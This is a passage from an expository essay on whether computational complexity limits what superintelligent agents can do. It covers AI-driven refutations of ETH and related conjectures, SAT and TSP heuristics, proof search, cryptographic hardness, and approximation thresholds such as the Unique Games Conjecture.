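Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything except try every choice. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, achieves the running time in the main theorem and has a threshold of 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The new algorithm is therefore slower than earlier ones on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

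Nobody seems to have repeated this calculation for the simpler proofs, so it is unclear whether they lower the threshold. O'Donnell and Kintali aimed for simplicity rather than good bounds. The news article *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) puts the crossover between Anthropic's algorithm and brute force at 10^10000 variables, but Szeider, unlike a news article, published a script that reproduces his figure.

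Better constants might not make the method practical. Even if the constant hidden by the O were 1, with logarithms to base 2, and the polynomial factor were ignored, OpenAI's running time would beat 1.307^n only above about 10^168 variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical satisfiability programs use.

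An assumed limit that specialists had relied on for 27 years was therefore false, but the new algorithm doesn't let anyone solve a 3-SAT instance they couldn't solve before. Its running time is still far above polynomial, so under the Cobham–Edmonds thesis 3-SAT is infeasible by every known method, as it was in September.

The result doesn't extend to the rest of NP either, because translating a problem into 3-SAT may increase the number of variables. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with n^2 variables, the algorithm takes 2^(n^2/√log n) steps, far more than the 2^n of a brute-force search. Fortnow notes that the algorithm therefore doesn't improve on the best method for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities), which still takes roughly 2^n steps.

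Researchers did lose a large body of conditional results. For example, ETH implied that the obvious way to find k vertices that are all joined to one another, which takes about n^k steps, is essentially optimal. That may still be true, but it needs a new argument. Aaronson's conjecture about graphs with 10^8 vertices is less affected, because it concerns only that size, which is far below any threshold yet calculated for the new algorithms. A limit on a real agent has to be a claim about finite sizes, which an asymptotic conjecture can at most support.

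### Exponents inside P

Two other conjectures, both about problems already in P, had been refuted three weeks earlier. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about n^3 steps, and a cleverer method takes n^2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the length of the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places, given the distances between them. The standard method takes n^3 steps. Specialists widely believed that no method could lower the 2 for 3SUM or the 3 for shortest paths by any fixed amount.

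In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, the second for whole-number distances. An Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6 per cent less than n^2, and constant factors could easily cancel that gain. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new exponent to halve the work.

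These changes make no difference under the thesis, because n^2 and n^1.9992 are both polynomial. A much larger change within P would make no difference either. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) suggests replacing the old conjecture with a weaker one, that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 1.5, "at least until AI gives" one with 1.499999. At a billion steps a second, and ignoring constants, an algorithm with exponent 1.5 would process a billion numbers in about nine hours instead of 32 years. For an agent with a deadline, a change within P could matter more than the refutation of ETH.

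### Limits that now have proofs

AI models also proved some limits in 2026. The most important concerns the permanent, which is the determinant's formula without the minus signs. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a polynomial-time method for the determinant, but nobody knows one for the permanent. If a table of 0s and 1s records which pupils are willing to work with which tutors, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off. Finding one such pairing is easy with methods like Edmonds's, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

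Valiant also proposed an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Roughly, VP contains the formulas that can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class whose hardest members include the permanent. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP amounts to the claim that the permanent needs more than polynomially many of these operations. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November 2026, with Lean versions. Fortnow outlines Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). It splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalization, the self-contradiction technique behind the time hierarchy theorem.

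Anthropic's lower bound is 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations for an n × n table, where the Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the bound equals n^((log n)^(1/3)), a power of n whose exponent grows very slowly. For a table with a million rows the exponent is about 2.7, and it reaches 10 only when n is 2^1000. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, but this theorem, too, guarantees little at realistic sizes.

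An agent might also avoid the limit, because an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while a computer can inspect the digits of a number and act on them. Fortnow gives a reason to think that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than computers. Deciding whether any input makes a logic circuit output "true" is NP-complete, even for very shallow circuits. The algebraic equivalent is deciding whether a circuit computes anything other than zero, which a computer can do by trying random numbers. VP ≠ VNP therefore doesn't imply P ≠ NP.

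A lower bound for matrix multiplication is more informative at particular sizes because its constant is explicit. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n^3 multiplications, and in October OpenAI brought the exponent down to about 2.25. In late November, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is half a billion operations, and even a superintelligent agent could not use fewer with such a method. But here too, nobody has ruled out a faster method that works on the digits directly.

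### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026, but the refutation of three hardness conjectures in one month raises the question of how well founded the belief in P ≠ NP is. About two years earlier, Gasarch had written down the grounds for all four conjectures. One ground they shared was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success. Given how the ETH algorithm came about, that now looks like poor evidence about what a superintelligent agent could find. Gasarch was more persuaded by another ground for P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so it represents every problem in NP, whereas 3SUM and shortest paths each represent only 15 or 20 equivalent problems.

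Expert confidence has barely moved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson gives his own as 97 per cent before the refutation of ETH, 95 per cent after it, and 96 per cent after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Specialists had never been as sure of the stronger conjectures. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture (a claim about approximate answers), but that neither was likely to be disproved soon. Ten years later, AI models refuted SETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

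AI has made no visible progress on P versus NP itself. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. P ≠ NP was not among them, and Aaronson thought this was "surely not for lack of trying". Fortnow thinks the question is far out of reach for both people and machines, because the new methods don't handle the full power of ordinary computation. Aaronson is less willing to guess and thinks a proof could come within days or take more than a year.

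Even a proof that settled whether P equals NP would not determine what an agent can do. If the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took n^1000 steps, P would equal NP and the thesis would class 3-SAT as feasible, but no agent could use the algorithm. If P and NP differ, 3-SAT could still have an algorithm that is fast at every input size an agent will encounter. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the conjecture that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. For a million variables, 2^(n^c) is about 10^301 if c is 1/2, and about 16 if c is 1/10.

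## Average-case instances and approximate answers

Complexity classes sort problems by how hard it is to solve their hardest inputs exactly. An agent may never encounter those inputs, and an answer slightly worse than the best is often good enough. Gwern gives the example of quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. On a million items it typically makes tens of millions of comparisons, but an unlucky starting order can raise that to about 500 billion. Programmers use it anyway because such orders almost never arise by chance, although an attacker can deliberately choose one to slow the program down.

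### Satisfiability and the travelling salesman

For a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, the method with the best proven bound on its running time would take a number of steps that is nearly 26,000 digits long. Yet Gwern cites an exact solution to a problem of that size. Gwern also cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, found by 2007, that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour.

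Programs manage this by first solving an easier problem, in which the route may use fractions of roads and need not form a single loop. The answer cannot be longer than the shortest real tour, so it gives a lower bound. The program then adds constraints that exclude this answer but no real tour, and the bound rises. If the bound reaches the length of a tour already found, that tour is the shortest possible. If it stops short, the gap limits how much longer that tour can be than the shortest one. People know the figure of 0.0474 per cent from this gap, without knowing the shortest tour.

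Satisfiability programs have made similar progress, and Gwern mentions planning problems with millions of variables and conditions. The leading method sets variables one at a time and works out what each choice forces. When choices clash, the program records a new condition that excludes the combination responsible, then returns to an earlier choice. A single new condition can rule out an enormous number of assignments. Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people will now rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for hard ones.

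Some formulas that are easy to write down still defeat these programs. The standard example is the pigeonhole formulas, which encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. A person sees at once that the formulas cannot be satisfied. The programs derive each condition they record from earlier ones by a simple rule, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". Any refutation of the pigeonhole formulas that uses only this rule is provably exponentially long. A program that can also add up inequalities finishes quickly, because the pigeons need at least n + 1 places and the holes supply at most n. An agent that could also use other kinds of reasoning would not find these formulas hard.

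### Protein folding

In his 2014 posts, Naam listed "some important scenarios of protein folding" among the exponentially difficult problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In simplified models of folding, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement.

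AlphaFold's success is consistent with the hardness theorems, which apply to algorithms that must handle every possible protein chain. Living things use chains that fold quickly and reliably, because evolution has weeded out most of the others, and AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures of this kind. It might well fail on a chain designed to fold badly, but biologists seldom need the shape of one. Naam had applied a worst-case result to a task in which the worst case rarely occurs.

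### Finding proofs

Theorem proving is a harder test, because no process like evolution has weeded out the difficult theorems. The problem in Gödel's 1956 letter, finding a proof of at most n symbols, is NP-complete. Trying every string is hopeless even for short proofs. Aaronson points out that if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer tries all 2^1000 candidates.

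In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. Complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million, since it would give a way to find the other proofs. Fortnow recalls the joke in Computational Complexity because AI systems have begun to find such proofs without P = NP. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI also wrote out the results in full in Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November and also used AI.

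These systems do not try every string. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how one of them proved a limit on the advantage of quantum computers. Many instances of an Anthropic model looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another's work.

In his 2017 survey, Aaronson warned that experience makes heuristics look better than they are, because people don't attempt searches they believe to be hopeless. One of his examples was a brute-force search for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis up to a billion lines long, which he thought people could seriously consider only if P = NP. The bias is real, but the example is less convincing now because there turned out to be ways to search for proofs other than brute force.

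NP-complete searches may succeed so often because the problems people choose have structure. Aaronson suggested in 2011 that people might do better than computers on search problems with "higher-level structure", such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. This fits the way mathematicians work, since they pick questions that connect with theories they already understand rather than drawing statements at random. Aaronson added that anyone who relies on this idea has to explain what the structure is, and why no efficient program could ever detect it. Programs now prove major theorems, so the second explanation is no longer needed, but nobody has explained what the structure is.

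Nobody can tell in advance which statements have the structure without a description of it. Some of the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve in October may have no short proof, and others may have one that is very hard to find, but complexity theory offers no way to tell which. Fortnow no longer tries to predict what AI will prove next.

He does think that AI is delivering most of what people once hoped for from P = NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that even if P and NP differ, satisfiability programs and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. A month earlier, he had asked what P = NP would let anyone do that they can't do today by other means, and he named only breaking codes.

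### Problems chosen to be hard

Codebreaking is different because cryptographers choose the instances. Aaronson answers the claim that heuristics nearly always succeed by pointing out that cryptography exists to make that claim false. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, meaning hardness on typical inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. Worst-case hardness is not enough because it guarantees only that some messages are hard to decode.

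How hard a typical instance is depends on the distribution it is drawn from. In random 3-SAT, almost every formula has a solution when there are few conditions per variable, and almost none does when there are many. The change comes at about 4.27 conditions per variable, and the difficult formulas seem to cluster there. Yet a method called survey propagation solves random 3-SAT quickly even extremely close to that ratio, though it fails badly on random 4-SAT.

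Under one distribution over inputs, the average case is provably as hard as the worst case. Each input's probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that prints it. If an algorithm fails anywhere, then "the first input on which this algorithm fails" is a short description, so that input has a substantial probability. No feasible procedure can draw samples from this distribution, so cryptographers cannot use it to generate hard instances. When Aaronson wrote, it was a longstanding open problem whether P ≠ NP guarantees hard instances that someone can feasibly generate. No one had ruled out the possibility that P and NP differ but an agent would almost never encounter a hard instance.

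A cryptographer must also know the answer to the hard instance. The basic tool is a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. To create a hard 3-SAT formula with a known solution, the cryptographer chooses a secret x, computes f(x), and translates the problem of finding an input that gives this output into a formula. Public-key encryption, which lets people communicate without first sharing a secret, also requires the function to be easy to invert for whoever holds the key. Every public-key scheme Aaronson knew of relied on the assumption that some particular problem is hard, and these problems have much more structure than any known NP-complete problem.

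The discrete logarithm is one of them. The problem starts with a prime number p and a number g whose powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by p. The task is to find x from the remainder h that g^x leaves. If p = 11, g = 2 and h = 9, then x = 6, because 2^6 = 64 = 5 × 11 + 9. For suitable primes with many hundreds of digits, nobody has published a fast method for an ordinary computer.

For a fixed p and g, random inputs are as hard as the worst ones. Suppose an algorithm succeeds on only 10 per cent of values of h, and someone needs the answer for one of the others. They can choose a random r and multiply h by g^r. The result is the remainder of g^(x + r), which is equally likely to be any nonzero remainder, so the algorithm has a 10 per cent chance of solving it. If it succeeds, subtracting r from its answer gives x, and raising g to that power confirms the result. In the example,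 r = 7 turns 9 into 8, which is 2^3, so x is 3 − 7 = −4. This is equivalent to 6, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every ten steps. If an attempt fails, they pick another r. A hundred attempts in a row fail only about once in 38,000, so an agent that can solve a tenth of these problems can solve the rest too.

As of 2017, nobody had shown anything similar for an NP-complete problem, and researchers knew of obstacles to doing so. The method works for discrete logarithms because the disguised problem is a random instance of the same problem, but translations between NP-complete problems nearly always turn a random instance into a very special one. The discrete logarithm problem is not known to be NP-complete, and Shor's quantum method for factoring also solves it.

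A particular scheme can thus fail without P = NP. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. One of Anthropic's models, working with a researcher, found a way to halve the effective key strength. For a scheme meant to withstand 2^128 steps, that would leave 2^64, which a million machines could complete in about five hours at a billion steps a second each. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the day after publication. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected.

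Aaronson notes that any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures, so a signature scheme doesn't need a problem with special structure. Designers usually accept some structure in return for speed and shorter signatures, but that structure gives an attacker something to exploit.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that even a rough answer to the closest vector problem is hard to find in the worst case. The problem asks for the point of a many-dimensional grid nearest to a given position. The result is relevant to post-quantum cryptography, but real schemes use randomly chosen grids, and worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee that the problem is hard on those.

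Restraining an agent with cryptography, as the Pebblebed essay proposes, also requires guarding against ways around the cryptography. Gwern lists methods that leaked documents attribute to the US National Security Agency, such as planting bugs in computers intercepted in the post and obtaining keys through legal orders. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. The one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key, is secure against any amount of intelligence. But it protects only the secrecy of the message, and somebody still has to keep the key safe.

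### Approximate answers

A key or a proof must be exactly right, but a route that is 1 per cent too long is still useful. For some problems, polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved this for the travelling salesman problem with cities on a flat map and straight-line distances. Arora's method divides the map into nested squares and lets the tour cross each boundary only at certain points. The restriction adds little to the tour's length and leaves far fewer tours to consider.

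The guarantee is impractical when ε is very small. Finding a tour within a fraction ε of the shortest takes about n × (log n)^(c/ε) steps, where c is a constant. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, guaranteeing a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest for 1,904,711 cities would take more than 10^2700 steps. The programs that achieved this figure had no such guarantee in advance, and bounded the error afterwards by comparing the tour's length with the lower bound.

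Other problems have a threshold above which approximation becomes NP-hard. Suppose every condition in a 3-SAT formula involves exactly three different variables. Only one of the eight ways to set those variables violates the condition, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, and a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that fraction. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even on formulas that have a perfect solution. His proof translates each instance of any NP problem into a formula. If the answer to the instance is yes, some assignment satisfies every condition, and if it is no, none satisfies much more than 7/8. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed 88 per cent could therefore distinguish the two cases, which would imply that P equals NP.

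Until 2026, nobody knew where the threshold lay for many problems, including Max-Cut. The goal in Max-Cut is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A random division cuts half the edges on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method based on semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming. It assigns each vertex an arrow in a high-dimensional space, so that the arrows of joined vertices point as far apart as possible, and then divides the arrows with a random plane through the origin. An edge whose arrows form an angle θ contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total being maximised, and the plane separates them with probability θ/π. This probability is always at least about 0.878 times the edge's contribution, so on average the method cuts at least 0.878 times as many edges as the best division.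 According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), earlier work had shown NP-hardness only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941.

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 in an attempt to settle such cases together. In a unique game, each vertex of a network must receive one of a fixed number of colours, and each edge has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If a colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find one by trying each colour for one vertex and following the rules outwards. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some colouring satisfies at least 99 per cent of the rules from networks in which none satisfies more than 1 per cent, and that the same holds for percentages closer to 100 and 0.

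An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in the autumn of 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) explains that the proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games in polynomial time, and that a Lean version in 475 files covers the full statement. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, described the code central to the proof as "some alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

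The theorem settles a large family of problems at once. Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that if the conjecture is true, semidefinite programming gives the best possible approximation for every constraint satisfaction problem (Quanta Magazine, *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture*, 2018). These problems include Max-Cut, so guaranteeing any fixed ratio above Goemans and Williamson's is NP-hard. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a separate proof of the Max-Cut result that doesn't use the conjecture, and another for vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen end. A simple method never chooses more than twice as many vertices as necessary, and guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is now known to be NP-hard. Earlier results had shown this only for factors below √2.

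If P and NP differ and the unique games conjecture is true, no agent restricted to polynomial time, however intelligent, can guarantee a Max-Cut answer with at least 0.879 of the maximum number of cut edges on every graph. It can still do better on particular graphs. In Goemans and Williamson's experiments on random graphs, their method usually came within about 4 per cent of the maximum. The semidefinite program also gives an upper bound on the number of edges any division can cut. By comparing its answer with this bound, an agent can often prove that the answer is better than the general guarantee.
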